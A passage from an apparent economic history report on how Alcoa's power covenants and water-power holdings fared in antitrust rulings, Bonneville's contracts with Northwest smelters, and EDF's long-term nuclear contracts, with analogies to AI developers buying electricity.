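- Two New Jersey businessmen had promised to keep out of the trade east of Denver for 20 years.

None of the clauses in the order concerned electricity. Alcoa had not told the government about several of its power covenants. At the later trial it said it had forgotten them, and Caffey accepted this. Arthur V. Davis, the company's chairman, testified that Alcoa had meant to cancel the remaining Niagara covenants some years before it did so. If that is true, the company was probably not enforcing them. But a power company whose contract contained such a covenant might still have refused to supply another smelter, even if no one at Alcoa remembered the covenant.

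The order also prohibited future contracts that would restrain trade in aluminium or prevent anyone from obtaining bauxite, alumina or aluminium. That list did not include electricity, though the wider ban on restraining trade could arguably have covered a covenant not to supply power to Alcoa's rivals. The undisclosed covenants lasted another eight or nine years.

### Three findings on water power

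The Federal Trade Commission investigated Alcoa between 1925 and 1930. Its examiner concluded in December 1929 that the company had no monopoly of water power, because it held only a small percentage of the world's available water power. The Commission upheld his findings. But the world was too large an area for judging whether Alcoa had a monopoly, since foreign smelters had to pay the tariff and shipping costs to reach American customers.

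Caffey used the United States instead. He had trouble working out what the government was alleging. Its lawyers said at one point that they were not claiming a monopoly of water power, only that Alcoa had taken so much of the power suited to making aluminium that nobody else could get any. They added that a partial monopoly of cheap power and a partial monopoly of bauxite would reinforce each other, because a newcomer needed both. Caffey mainly considered whether Alcoa monopolised water power, and called that charge "entirely without foundation".

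At the end of 1937 Alcoa had 408,000 horsepower (about 306 MW) of developed capacity in the United States. Running continuously, this would have generated only 2.3% of the electricity the country produced in 1938. Government statistics for 1935 listed 1,883 undeveloped sites that together could have produced 276 billion kilowatt-hours a year, more than twice the country's entire output in 1938. An Alcoa engineer testified that 9.9 to 11 million horsepower of undeveloped capacity was suitable for aluminium, about 25 times what Alcoa had. The government's only witness on the subject had not searched for sites in the United States himself.

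These figures are less helpful for the years when the Niagara covenants were in force. American hydroelectric plants produced less than 3.8 million kilowatts in 1920, compared with more than 11 million by the end of 1938. An undeveloped site was also a poor substitute for a power company with electricity to sell. Caffey excused Alcoa for buying sites early on the ground that dams had to be planned long in advance. A newcomer would have faced the same delay without existing smelters to earn money in the meantime.

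Hand agreed with Caffey on this charge. Alcoa had bought some sites that it did not fully use, but its output had grown so fast that the purchases were weak evidence of a plan to block competitors. Buying for future needs was innocent if the company honestly believed it would have them. Almost any fast-growing company could pass that test, and a frontier AI developer that bought power several years ahead could make the same defence.

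| Decision | On electricity | On aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| Trade commission examiner, 1929 | No monopoly of water power | Imports competed with Alcoa's metal |
| Caffey, 1941 | No monopoly of water power, and no purchases beyond reasonable needs | No unlawful monopoly |
| Hand, 1945 | No proof that Alcoa bought sites to block competitors | Unlawful monopoly of new ingot |

All three therefore rejected the broad charge about water power. Caffey and Hand disagreed about the market for the metal.

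### A river that three buyers wanted

The government's most detailed evidence about electricity concerned the Saguenay River in Quebec, where the financier James B. Duke controlled two large power sites. Alcoa began negotiating for power there in 1922. In 1924 Duke also talked to George Haskell, the head of a machine tool company, and to the Uihlein brothers, who were former brewers. Haskell and the Uihleins were considering making aluminium. In 1925 Alcoa acquired the lower site by merging with one of Duke's companies. After Duke's death, it also acquired just over half of the company that owned the upper site and leased 100,000 horsepower there for 50 years.

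This looks like Gilbert and Newbery's case of a monopolist outbidding newcomers for something scarce. The government argued that Alcoa had paid far too much for the lower site, as a company might to keep rivals out. Alcoa paid in shares, which the government valued at $29 million by one method and $65 million by another. Caffey thought such a wide gap discredited both methods. He accepted Alcoa's figure of $17 million and found no overpayment.

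Caffey also found that neither Haskell nor the Uihleins had ever reached an agreement with Duke, and that the Uihleins had told Alcoa they were giving up on aluminium. Davis testified that Duke had said he did not enter the business himself because he could not get any bauxite. Davis was an interested witness, and Duke had died by then. If his account is accurate, controlling one of the best power sites in North America was not enough to make someone an aluminium producer.

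Alcoa never used power from the lower site to make aluminium, which still favours the government's account. It sold the power to others until Aluminium Limited took over the site in 1938. Alcoa said that it had originally planned to develop the lower site after building its new smelter nearby, taking power from the upper site in the meantime, and that it had bought a share in the upper site only after Duke died. Hand held only that this explanation was plausible enough for the trial judge, Caffey, to accept, not that it was the likeliest. An appeal court could overturn a finding about motive only if it was clearly wrong, and Caffey had watched Davis testify for seven weeks.

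### What Hand's ruling rested on

Hand first had to measure Alcoa's share of the market for "virgin" ingot, meaning bars of metal made from ore rather than scrap. Caffey had arrived at 33% for 1929 to 1938 by counting scrap as competition and leaving out the metal that Alcoa used in its own products. Including that metal raised the share to 64%. Hand included it but left out scrap, because Alcoa had made most of the original metal and could allow for its return as scrap when deciding how much to produce. This gave Alcoa an average share of over 90% from 1934 to 1938. He thought that 90% was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly not enough.

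Having a monopoly was not unlawful in itself, since a company might be the last survivor in a shrinking market or win by skill. Hand decided that Alcoa had done more than this because it had kept enlarging its capacity before anyone else could enter. Its output grew from under 42 million pounds in 1912 to about 327 million. (Hand dates the larger figure to 1934, but it probably belongs to a later year, because he puts average American output for 1932 to 1935 at only 96 million pounds.) In his view, nothing could shut out newcomers more effectively than meeting each rise in demand with capacity already in place.

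Hand ruled against Alcoa even though he assumed that it had done nothing else wrong after 1912, and he said that no special intent to exclude was necessary. He noted that Alcoa had tried to strengthen its position by unlawful means between 1909 and 1912, which helped to show that it had not gained its monopoly merely by chance. But he did not treat the power covenants as the reason the monopoly lasted until 1940. He also did not need to find that Alcoa had overcharged anyone, and its profits over 50 years had averaged only about 10% of the capital invested.

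Hand separately ruled illegal a "price squeeze" on companies that bought Alcoa's ingot and competed with it in making sheet. He postponed the remedy for the monopoly until after the war, when the government would have new smelters to sell. The district court ruled on the remedy in 1950.

An AI company would be unlikely to lose a case on the same reasoning today. OpenAI had about 28% of the computing capacity used by the five largest developers at the end of 2025, below even the share that Hand said was too small to be a monopoly. His reasoning about expansion would matter only if one developer moved far ahead of the others.

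### Did Alcoa buy any electricity?

According to Krattenmaker and Salop's 1987 article, Alcoa made contracts with several power companies in 1914 in which it bought no electricity, only their agreement not to supply its rivals. These would be "naked" contracts, and Krattenmaker and Salop say it would be hard to think of any efficiency benefit to justify one.

The court records contradict this. Hand describes the covenants as clauses in the contracts by which Alcoa secured power for its smelters. Caffey likewise calls Alcoa's Canadian subsidiary the purchaser in the later Shawinigan contracts. The date is also doubtful, since Caffey places the Niagara covenants between 1895 and 1905 and the first Canadian one in 1899.

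The correction weakens the example but does not invalidate it. If Alcoa was a large and reliable customer, its contracts may have helped power companies finance their plants. But Alcoa did not need the covenant to buy the electricity, so a court could have struck out the covenant and left the purchase in place.

Lopatka and Godek (1992) rejected the Alcoa example in *Another Look at ALCOA: Raising Rivals' Costs Does Not Improve the View*. Krattenmaker and Salop's two-step test can be used to check the example against the court records.

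The records favour the sceptics on the first step, whether rivals' costs rose. Caffey's discussion of the covenants mentions no smelter that a power company at Niagara or Shawinigan turned away. He also noted that the government, in its case about the Saguenay purchases, named only Duke, Haskell and the Uihleins as having been kept out of aluminium in Canada. The lack of a named victim is not conclusive, because a company that expects to be refused may never apply, but it is a serious gap in a case whose trial produced some 58,000 pages of testimony and exhibits.

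The effect on a rival's costs was probably modest too, if it could find power elsewhere. Alcoa's 50-year lease on the Saguenay cost $12 a year per horsepower, or about 0.18 cents per kilowatt-hour, which put the electricity in a pound of aluminium at 1.8 cents. Paying double would have added 1.8 cents a pound. For comparison, scrap ingot usually sold for one or two cents less than new metal, a difference that Hand thought too small to support a monopoly. A rival that could find no power would have been much worse off, because it might have had to build a dam. The dam at Alcoa's lower site on the Saguenay took from 1925 to 1931 to build.

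The evidence is more mixed on the second step, whether Alcoa gained power over prices. Hand thought that the threat of imports probably limited Alcoa's prices, but that the tariff and transport costs let the company charge what it liked up to that limit. Until 1912 Alcoa also had agreements with foreign producers that kept out or restricted their metal. The covenants and these agreements would have worked best together, since the covenants obstructed new American smelters and the agreements restrained imports that might have replaced those smelters' output.

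### The covenants among the other barriers

Several barriers protected Alcoa at the same time, and their dates help to separate them.

| Barrier to a new American smelter | Years in force |
|---|---|
| Hall patent | 1889–1906 |
| Bradley patent | 1892–1909 |
| Power covenants at Niagara Falls | 1895–1921 |
| Bauxite clauses in the General Chemical and Norton contracts | 1905–1912 |
| Alcoa's agreements with foreign producers | Until 1912 |
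| Tariff on imported aluminium | Before and after 1909 |

Until February 1909, the patents were enough by themselves to keep out competitors. After that, the Niagara covenants could have kept out a lawful competitor for about 12 years. No other company produced ingot in the United States during those years or in the 19 years after the covenants ended, so the covenants cannot be the main reason that Alcoa was still the only producer in 1940.

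The covenants could have helped Alcoa indirectly, if keeping out a competitor in 1910 gave it time to become too large to challenge. The best test is the Southern Aluminum Company, which French producers set up after the 1912 decree, while the covenants were still in force. A smelter needs power, so the founders presumably expected to get it. The venture was over by the end of 1914, and Alcoa bought what remained of the plant in 1915. The company is weak evidence of free entry, because Hand concluded from letters between the French producers and Alcoa that the French had never meant to be ordinary competitors.

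Alcoa's share of the virgin ingot available in the United States, including metal from its own Canadian smelters, fell from nearly 91% in 1912 to about 72% in 1913. The court had cancelled the agreement with the Swiss producer in June 1912, but Congress also lowered tariffs in October 1913, so the court order was not the only cause. Still, the drop suggests that removing limits on imports quickly weakened Alcoa's position. Cancelling the Niagara covenants in 1921 brought no new American smelter.

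It took about four tons of bauxite to make one ton of aluminium. A state geologist testified that Alcoa owned 48% of the Arkansas bauxite that was good enough for aluminium, far below the 90% that the government alleged. But his estimate dates from 1940, and prospective rivals in earlier decades may not have known about the other deposits. One of the Uihleins looked into the supply in about 1917 and believed that Alcoa owned all the bauxite worth having in Arkansas. In 1924 Haskell told Duke that he knew of none in the country that Alcoa did not own. Caffey thought both searches were superficial, but a mistaken belief that no ore was available could have discouraged an investor as much as a real shortage.

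Hand put most weight on Alcoa's scale and experience as a barrier to entry. A newcomer would have faced a company that already had trained staff, customers and new capacity ready for every increase in demand. None of these advantages required a power covenant, although Alcoa could not have expanded without more electricity.

Alcoa still owned its dam sites after its Niagara covenants ended, and a court could not remove that advantage by striking out a clause. It had bought the sites early and cheaply enough to expand when it chose. But they held only a small part of the country's hydroelectric potential, and they were not enough even for Alcoa's needs. Between 1936 and 1940 the company signed contracts for electricity from federal dams in the Tennessee Valley and at Bonneville, on the Columbia River.

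## Public hydropower and the aluminium smelters of the Pacific Northwest

The federal government sold electricity from its dams to Alcoa's competitors as well as to Alcoa. By 1950 two newcomers, Reynolds and Kaiser, owned almost half of the country's smelting capacity, and most of it ran on federal power. Four of their six smelters were in the Pacific Northwest, where the Bonneville Power Administration (Bonneville), a federal agency, sells electricity from government dams on the Columbia River and its tributaries. The region's smelters depended on Bonneville's contracts for decades. In 2000 and 2001 some of those contracts were worth more than the aluminium the smelters could make with the power, but most of the smelters closed under the contracts that followed.

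### How Reynolds and Kaiser got in

Reynolds Metals, the largest American maker of aluminium foil, opened a smelter at Listerhill, Alabama, in May 1941, with power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs federal dams in the South. That September it opened another at Longview, Washington, with power from Bonneville. Reynolds borrowed the $22.4 million cost of the two smelters and an alumina plant from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency. These details come from Chief Judge Knox's 1950 ruling on the remedy for the monopoly that Hand had found.

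During the war the government paid for nine smelters, with far more capacity than Reynolds had built. They could make about 1,340 million pounds a year, nearly three times what Alcoa's own plants could make at the end of 1940. Alcoa built eight of the nine. After the war the government leased and then sold two to Reynolds and two to Kaiser on very easy terms. For the main plants the buyers paid 5% down and the rest over 25 years at 4% interest, and they could pay in aluminium. Knox estimated that the plants Reynolds bought in 1949 were worth $45.5 million more than it paid, and Kaiser's $27.3 million more.

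| Company | Share of US smelting, 1940 | Capacity, 1950 (million pounds a year) | Share of capacity, 1950 | Share of all aluminium supplies, 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa | 100% | 739.5 | 51% | 46.8% |
| Reynolds | 0 | 449.9 | 31% | 22.0% |
| Kaiser | 0 | 264.8 | 18% | 15.3% |

The last column also includes imports and scrap, which made up the remaining 15.9%. Measured by capacity, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 10,000 to about 3,900, still more than twice the level that American agencies now call highly concentrated.

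Knox refused to break up Alcoa. Alcoa had only one alumina plant as efficient as its rivals', few people outside the three companies knew how to run an aluminium business, and he thought that a weak fourth producer would probably fail. He ordered the large shareholders who controlled both Alcoa and Aluminium Limited, its former Canadian business, to sell their shares in one or the other. He expected the Canadian company to compete harder than any company he could create by splitting Alcoa, and he let the government come back to court within five years if competition proved weak.

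### Cheap power or cheap plants?

Knox attributed the new competition almost entirely to the sale of the government plants, and his capacity figures support him. About 78% of the newcomers' capacity was in plants that the government had built, and the other 22% was in the two that Reynolds built with the federal loan, so federal money had helped finance all of it. Federal power supplied about 79% of the capacity. The rest was Reynolds's smelter at Jones Mills, Arkansas, which ran on electricity that Reynolds generated from gas or bought from a local utility.

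Alcoa opened its own smelter on Bonneville power at Vancouver, Washington, in 1940, a year before Reynolds opened at Longview. Federal power put a newcomer on nearly the same footing as a company that owned dams. Knox estimated that a smelter paying more than 4 mills (0.4 cents) per kilowatt-hour could not compete. Kaiser paid Bonneville about 2 mills, roughly what Alcoa paid at most of its plants.

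| Cost per pound of metal, first nine months of 1949 (cents) | Alcoa | Reynolds | Kaiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.78 | 2.32 | 1.81 |
| Raw materials | 4.00 | 3.71 | 5.18 |
| Other manufacturing costs | 4.73 | 5.01 | 4.64 |
| **Total** | **10.51** | **11.04** | **11.63** |

Kaiser's costs were 1.12 cents a pound above Alcoa's, and power accounted for only 0.03 cents of the difference. The main reason was raw materials, because Kaiser bought 92% of its bauxite from Alcoa and had to send alumina by rail from Louisiana to Washington. Cheap public power removed only one of Alcoa's advantages. Alcoa could also still borrow at 3% or less without pledging property, while Reynolds and Kaiser paid around 4% and had mortgaged nearly everything they owned.

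### Bonneville's contracts and the rule of first call

In 1950 the smelters' contracts with Bonneville had between six and 17 years left to run. They covered firm power, which Bonneville had to deliver, and sometimes "secondary" power, which it sold only when the rivers were high. At Vancouver, secondary power had recently been available for at least seven months of the year.

Federal law gives public utilities and cooperatives priority in buying Bonneville's power, a rule known as public preference. The rule had little effect on the smelters while the dams produced more than the utilities needed. *The Northwest's Hydroelectric Heritage* (Blumm, 1983) cites a study showing that six aluminium companies bought nearly 24 billion kilowatt-hours in fiscal 1978, more than a third of the federal system's output. That is equivalent to a constant load of about 2,700 MW, though the industry employed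 only about 0.5% of the region's non-farm workers.

By then the region's demand was outgrowing its dams, and the smelters had the lowest priority for federal power. Congress responded with the Pacific Northwest Electric Power Planning and Conservation Act of 1980, which extended their access to it. In return, the smelters temporarily funded a scheme that helped households and small farms served by private utilities, and let Bonneville interrupt part of their supply when it needed reserves. The public utilities soon sued over the new contracts. An appeals court ruled in 1982 that Bonneville had broken the preference rule by giving the smelters priority for power beyond its firm supply, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1984.

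The act preserved the smelters' power supply but did not prevent price increases. *Forecasting Electricity Demand Of The Region's Aluminum Plants*, a draft paper of about 2002 from the regional planning council that the act created, reports that Bonneville's rates rose by nearly 500% between 1979 and 1984, largely because of the cost of new power plants. For a while Bonneville tied the smelters' rate to the world price of aluminium so that they could keep running when the metal was cheap. Later the smelters gave up their long-term contracts in exchange for more freedom to buy on the wholesale market. Bonneville cut its supply to about 60% of their demand in 1996 and set it at about 45%, or 1,425 MW, in 2001. At full output the ten smelters would have used about 3,150 MW, or 15% of the region's electricity.

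### When the power was worth more than the metal

A shortage in California's partly deregulated electricity market drove up power prices across the West in 2000, and drought in the Northwest made matters worse. By late January 2001, power at the Northwest's main trading point cost between $290 and $500 per MWh during peak hours. *CFAC shuts down* (Hanners, 2020), a history of the smelter at Columbia Falls, Montana, reports that the smelter's managers put their break-even power price at about $30 per MWh.

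The general manager of the Columbia Falls smelter told reporters that "the power is just so much more valuable than the metal." Based on the planning council's figures, the smelter used about 17 MWh to make a tonne of aluminium. At $300 per MWh, that electricity was worth about $5,200, while the tonne sold for about $1,650.

Three companies, Kaiser, Golden Northwest and the Columbia Falls Aluminum Company, could act on this because their 1996 contracts allowed them to resell Bonneville's power if they cut production.

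Kaiser stopped smelting in Washington State in December 2000. It had bought 190 MW of power from Bonneville at $22.40 per MWh and sold it back for more than $500 per MWh, according to a news story reposted by EconEdLink, a website for teachers. The Seattle Times' *Kaiser will shut down aluminum production* (2000) put the proceeds from that month's power at $52 million. Kaiser expected $260 million from energy sales in the first quarter of 2001, before costs, according to the Spokane Journal of Business' *Kaiser's annual report hints at cloudy future*.

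These power sales probably kept Kaiser Aluminum in profit. Its *Form 10-Q* (2001) gives an operating profit of $151.7 million for the first nine months of the year, including a net gain of $198.9 million from "non-recurring operating items". Without that gain, it would have had an operating loss of about $47 million. The gain may also cover one-off items other than power sales, so it is only a rough guide to what the electricity earned.

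On 18 January 2001, the Columbia Falls company agreed with Bonneville to close its smelter for the rest of the year and resell the 171 MW due under its contract until the end of September. Bonneville was to receive at least $60 million of the proceeds. The company had to spend part of the rest on laid-off workers' wages, payments to suppliers and a new source of power, and its manager expected about $60 million to be left over. One estimate at the time, that the company could sell nearly $1.2 billion of power, assumed sales of 345 MW, about twice the amount in the deal, at the highest price for the rest of the year.

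Smelters without resale rights had much less bargaining power. Bonneville offered some of them, including Longview, money to stay shut (Aluminum Industry Study Group minutes, 2001). By June it was paying $20 per MWh under these agreements, according to GlobeSt's *Smelter owner agrees to stay offline* (2001). Part of the gap between this and Kaiser's $500 reflects timing, since Kaiser sold at the height of the crisis. But a smelter that cannot resell its power loses only the profit on its metal by closing, so it will accept far less than one that can.

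By mid-summer all ten smelters had stopped normal production, and the council said this played a key role in preventing electricity shortages. Bonneville probably passed the cost on to its other customers, since it had bought back power at more than $500 that it had sold at $22.40.

A long contract at a fixed price is therefore an asset, even if the buyer has no use for the power. Its value is the difference between the market price and the contract price, multiplied by the remaining megawatt-hours. Suppose an AI developer holds a contract for 500 MW at $60 per MWh and the market price rises to $100. The power is then worth $175 million a year more than the developer pays for it, an advantage over a newcomer paying the market price. But the developer also has a reason to sell any power it does not need, because hoarding it means giving up that gain.

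AI developers would be much slower than smelters to shut down, because idle chips cost them far more than expensive electricity does. In a shortage like that of 2001, data centres would have kept drawing power at prices that closed every smelter in the region. Developers with late or unfinished sites would be more likely to sell their power.

### What happened when the contracts ended

The resale rights expired on 30 September 2001. Kaiser's next contract covered only about 40% of what its two smelters needed at full output, barred resale, and was likely to cost 20% to 60% more. The Columbia Falls company had promised in its January deal never to argue that it had a right to federal power after September 2006.

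The council's draft explains why so few plants came back. The council estimated what nine of the smelters could afford to pay for electricity if aluminium sold for $1,500 a tonne, about the average of recent years. One was efficient enough to run at a wide range of electricity prices, and three could pay around $30 per MWh. The other five needed power below $25, but the council expected market prices of $35 to $40. It also estimated the effect of Bonneville offering each smelter 100 MW at $28. With the market at $40, the offer raised the smelters' expected demand only from 1,013 MW to 1,187 MW, because cheap power for part of a plant's needs was not enough for an old smelter competing with newer ones abroad.

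Kaiser's smelters at Mead and Tacoma never reopened, nor did the smelters at Longview and Troutdale. These four had accounted for 39% of the region's smelting load. Columbia Falls restarted part of its capacity in 2002 and closed in 2009. Alcoa reopened its two remaining plants but idled Wenatchee around the end of 2015 and Ferndale, near Bellingham, in 2020. It announced in 2023 that Ferndale would not reopen.

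In their last years, the surviving smelters received money instead of electricity. The Bonneville Power Administration (2006) planned to give three remaining aluminium companies benefits equivalent to 560 MW, costing at most $59 million a year, or about $12 per MWh. According to its later *Record of Decision* on payments to Alcoa, Alcoa and the Columbia Falls company signed contracts for 2007 to 2011, which the public utilities challenged. In 2008 an appeal court held that Bonneville was allowed to sell power to smelters but not required to, and that these payments did not meet its obligation to keep rates low. Bonneville paid Alcoa another $25.6 million under a stopgap agreement, which the same court also rejected.

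Bonneville then went back to selling Alcoa actual power, but market prices fell below what Alcoa was paying, so the contract favoured the seller. The smelters had a strong position while their contracts ran, but at each renewal somebody else decided how much power they could buy, at what price, and whether they could resell it. AI companies that sign for 15 or 20 years will face the same question of who sets the terms when their contracts end, although most will be dealing with private power companies that have no legal duty to favour other customers.

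### Smelters that own their dams

A smelter that owns its dams does not have to renew a power contract with a supplier. The mining company Rio Tinto acquired power stations on the Saguenay River in Quebec when it bought Alcan, the successor to Aluminium Limited, in 2007. They include the lower site that Alcoa had acquired from James B. Duke. In British Columbia, Rio Tinto owns the Kemano power station, which has a capacity of about 900 MW and has supplied the smelter at Kitimat since 1954. The company finished rebuilding that smelter in 2015, the year Alcoa decided to idle Wenatchee.

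Owning dams can also give a smelter a large cost advantage. In 1949 Alcoa's plant at Badin, North Carolina, got all its electricity from company dams at about 1 mill per kilowatt-hour, half what Kaiser paid Bonneville. As an illustration with modern prices, an old dam might cost $10 per MWh to run when the market price is $40. A smelter that owned the dam and used 14 MWh per tonne would then make aluminium for $420 a tonne less than one buying at the market price.

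But the owner could also sell that electricity for $40, so owning cheap hydropower protects a company's income from electricity more reliably than it protects smelting. Alcoa stopped making aluminium at Badin in the 2000s, kept selling power from the dams, and sold the dams in 2017. Even as owner, Alcoa needed a new federal licence for the dams after the old one expired in 2008, and North Carolina's government spent years opposing its application. Kitimat has lasted longer partly because it is remote and has fewer potential buyers for its power.

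### Data centres on smelter sites

Electricity also makes a closed smelter valuable. Century Aluminum's plant at Hawesville, Kentucky, stopped production in 2022 because of high power costs, and more than 600 jobs were lost. The site kept its 482 MW grid connection, according to AlCircle's *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role*. *Century Aluminum Sale to TeraWulf Brings New Data Center Plans* (Boling, 2026) reports that Century completed the sale of about 750 acres there on 2 February 2026. The buyer, TeraWulf, plans a campus for AI and other high-performance computing. Century kept a minority stake in the project (Bell, 2026, *Century's Hawesville smelter sale in the context of US primary aluminum*), so it will share in any profit.

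A data centre can pay far more than a smelter for the same connection. Getting 482 MW one year sooner would be worth $2.4 billion to $2.7 billion to a developer with its chips ready, based on the earlier estimate of the cost of delay.

Other sites may follow. In April 2026 Alcoa was close to selling its Massena East site in New York to NYDIG, a bitcoin mining company, and had been trying to sell a total of ten former smelter sites, according to Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026).

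Smelting at Hawesville and Massena East had ended before these buyers arrived, so neither data centre buyer outbid a working smelter. But the sales make it much harder for aluminium production to return. They also put large grid connections on the market for any company with enough money, and neither buyer is a hyperscaler. A smaller AI developer could rent space from a landlord such as TeraWulf, although it would be bidding against the hyperscalers.

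## French nuclear contracts, from heavy industry to data centres

Most large electricity buyers in France have to take one seller into account, the state-owned Électricité de France (EDF), which runs all the country's nuclear reactors. EDF expects the reactors to produce 350 to 370 TWh in 2026, according to its half-year results presentation, *Résultats semestriels 2026* (2026). Since 2007, competition authorities have repeatedly had to consider how much of its nuclear output EDF may commit in advance, for how long, and to whom.

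Long power contracts can shut out rival power companies, which have hardly anyone to sell to if EDF signs up most large customers for many years. They can also leave other customers without enough power if a few customers sign up for most of it. The first big case was about rivals, whereas the concern about AI is mainly about other customers.

### The case against EDF's long contracts

In 2007, the European Commission opened antitrust proceedings against EDF for possible abuse of a dominant position. According to European Sources Online, the Commission was investigating whether EDF's contracts with industrial customers kept new electricity suppliers out of the French market. The Commission also objected to restrictions on resale. About 60 industrial customers had exclusive long-term contracts, according to Electricity Forum's *EU drops EDF antitrust charges*.

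The European Commission sent EDF formal charges in December 2008 (Agence Europe, *Commission ends EDF investigation*, 2010). EDF offered commitments, and the Commission made them legally binding on 17 March 2010 (European Commission, 2010). The Commission closed the case without deciding whether EDF had broken the law, but it could fine EDF up to 10% of its annual revenue if it broke the commitments.

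The commitments covered customers that used at least 7 GWh a year, which is equivalent to a constant load of only 0.8 MW. These customers together used somewhere between 90 and 110 TWh a year. EDF promised them four things:

- At least 60% of the volume under contract would return to the market each year, and at least 65% on average over the whole period.
- No new contract would last more than five years.
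- Every offer would include an option to buy some power from another supplier.
- Customers could resell their electricity without any fee or penalty.

The resale promise ran for ten years from January 2011. The others ran for ten years from January 2010, but would end early if EDF's share of this market was 40% or less for two years running.

The rule on returning volume to the market spread a contract's annual volume evenly over the contract's length. A one-year contract counted in full, because the customer was free to leave at the end. A five-year contract for 100 GWh a year counted as 20 GWh in each year. If the customer could leave without penalty after three years, EDF could count the contract as a three-year one.

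Suppose EDF sold only one-year and five-year contracts, and x is the share of its volume in one-year contracts. The share returned to the market each year is then

x + (1 − x)/5.

This reaches 65% only if x is at least 56%, so EDF could put no more than 44% of its volume on five-year terms. The rule therefore let some customers have long contracts while keeping most of the market open to rival suppliers. It did not limit how much power any one customer could buy or protect small customers from being outbid by large ones.

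### Exeltium, a buyers' consortium

A group of electricity-intensive companies formed a consortium, Exeltium, to buy nuclear power together from EDF on very long contracts. In 2007 the Commission had concerns about this plan because of the length of the contracts and the large volumes EDF was to supply.

EDF (2010) reported that Exeltium paid a first advance of €1.7 billion at the end of April 2010 and that deliveries began on 1 May. The contract runs until 30 April 2034, a term of 24 years, which is almost five times the limit EDF had just accepted for its large industrial customers. EDF's commitments do not mention Exeltium. The exception may have been possible because Exeltium passes the power it buys on to its shareholders instead of consuming it.

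Exeltium now has 24 members, according to Enerdata's *EDF agrees 30 TWh power supply for French energy-intensive industries until 2034* (2026). They make chemicals, metals, materials, paper and food, and include Rio Tinto and the paper maker Clairefontaine. Split equally among 24 companies, the first advance would have been about €71 million each. In January 2026 EDF agreed to supply up to about 30 TWh more before the contract ends, again in return for an advance payment (EDF, 2026). Spread evenly over that period, 30 TWh is about 410 MW of continuous power.

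The consortium has lasted 16 years and arranged to buy more, so it seems to suit its members. It is less clear that this model helps small buyers. It let a paper company buy on the same contract as Rio Tinto, but only companies with heavy, steady consumption and the money to pay years ahead could join, and it did nothing for companies outside the group.

Smaller AI developers would find it hard to copy Exeltium. Its members work in several industries, while AI developers would be sharing an essential input with direct competitors. AI developers' needs also change much faster. OpenAI's data centre capacity more than tripled in 2025, and a company growing at that rate can hardly know how much power it will want in 24 years.

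### The right to buy at a regulated price

France also gave rival power companies direct access to EDF's nuclear output, at first on a small scale. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Deregulation in the market for electricity supplies* (2007) describes how EDF promised, in a competition case, to auction contracts for 1,500 MW to other suppliers, for five years with an option on ten more. That capacity was enough for those suppliers to quadruple their retail sales.

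A much larger scheme, known by its French initials as ARENH, ran from 1 July 2011 to 31 December 2025. It entitled other suppliers to buy part of the output of EDF's existing reactors at a regulated price, so EDF could not keep all its nuclear power for its own customers. According to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2020*, the scheme covered up to 150 TWh a year from 2020, or about two fifths of what the reactors now produce. Data centres had no right to buy this power directly, but could benefit through their suppliers.

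Long-term contracts and a tax on EDF's nuclear revenue have replaced ARENH. The state taxes that revenue above a certain threshold and uses the money to reduce customers' bills. This gives customers some protection when prices are high, but those who want to fix a price in advance need a long-term contract with EDF or another generator.

In 2024 the data centre company Equinix signed power purchase agreements with the wind developer wpd for 300 GWh a year from seven new wind farms in France. Such contracts add generating capacity, but they are less common in France than in some neighbouring countries, partly because French wholesale prices are lower than the cost of generating power from new wind and solar farms.

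### What an allocation contract provides

EDF's own long-term product is the nuclear production allocation contract (CAPN). The buyer gets a share of whatever the existing reactors produce and pays the same share of their costs. EDF began offering these contracts to energy-intensive companies at the end of 2023 and later extended them to other suppliers and to any customer using more than 7 GWh a year. The most detailed description is in EDF's *Call for Expression of Interest (AMI)* (2025), which proposed an auction of 1,800 MW for 10 or 15 years. Individually negotiated contracts may have different terms.

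The buyer's share is the capacity it signs up for divided by the capacity of the whole fleet, which is 61,370 MW. A buyer of 100 MW therefore gets 0.163% of the output. Reactors stop for refuelling and repairs, so this is much less than 100 MW around the clock:

| Annual output of the fleet | Energy for a 100 MW contract | Equivalent constant supply |
|---|---|---|
| 310 TWh (contract floor) | 505 GWh | 58 MW |
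| 360 TWh | 587 GWh | 67 MW |
| 410 TWh (contract ceiling) | 668 GWh | 76 MW |

A data centre drawing a steady 100 MW would use 876 GWh a year, so in a typical year it would have to get about a third of its electricity elsewhere. The buyer shares the risk of low output, but the contract limits its losses if production falls below the floor. EDF keeps the benefit of any output above the ceiling.

The buyer pays in two parts. The auction sets an initial contribution in euros per kilowatt, which the buyer pays in full on signing. It then pays a monthly share of operating, maintenance, investment and fuel costs. This protects the buyer from jumps in market prices, but it has to pay more if the reactors become more expensive to run, and could end up paying more than the market price. It may audit the costs and resell the power freely, but must promise not to damage the image of nuclear energy.

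The financial guarantees are easier for large companies to provide. To bid in the auction, a company with a credit rating of at least BBB+, which indicates a fairly safe borrower, can use a guarantee from its parent company, and a parent bidding for itself needs none. A company with a lower rating or none must provide a bank guarantee or a cash deposit covering its entire first-round bid for the initial contribution. Once deliveries begin, every buyer needs a bank guarantee for two months of payments.

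How much this matters depends on the size of the initial contribution. At an illustrative €500 per kilowatt, 100 MW would cost €50 million on signing. Spread over 15 years at 587 GWh a year, that is less than €6 per MWh before interest. It is also about 1% of the $5 billion that 100 MW of AI data centre would cost at Stargate's announced price. A well-funded developer could easily afford this, but the burden would be much heavier for a landlord that owns only the building.

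### Who has signed

Data4, which runs data centres for other businesses, was the first data centre company to sign. Its contract, announced in September 2025, gives it 40 MW of the nuclear fleet's capacity for 12 years, along with a share of the costs and risks. Deliveries were due to start in 2026, at about 230 GWh a year. That is an average of 26 MW, or about 2% of what Amazon's New Carlisle site can draw. Data4 said in its joint announcement with EDF that the contract would keep its long-term costs under control, which would benefit its clients.

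The Autorité de la concurrence says in an English summary of its 2025 study that data centre operators have placed several orders, but it names only Data4 in the study.

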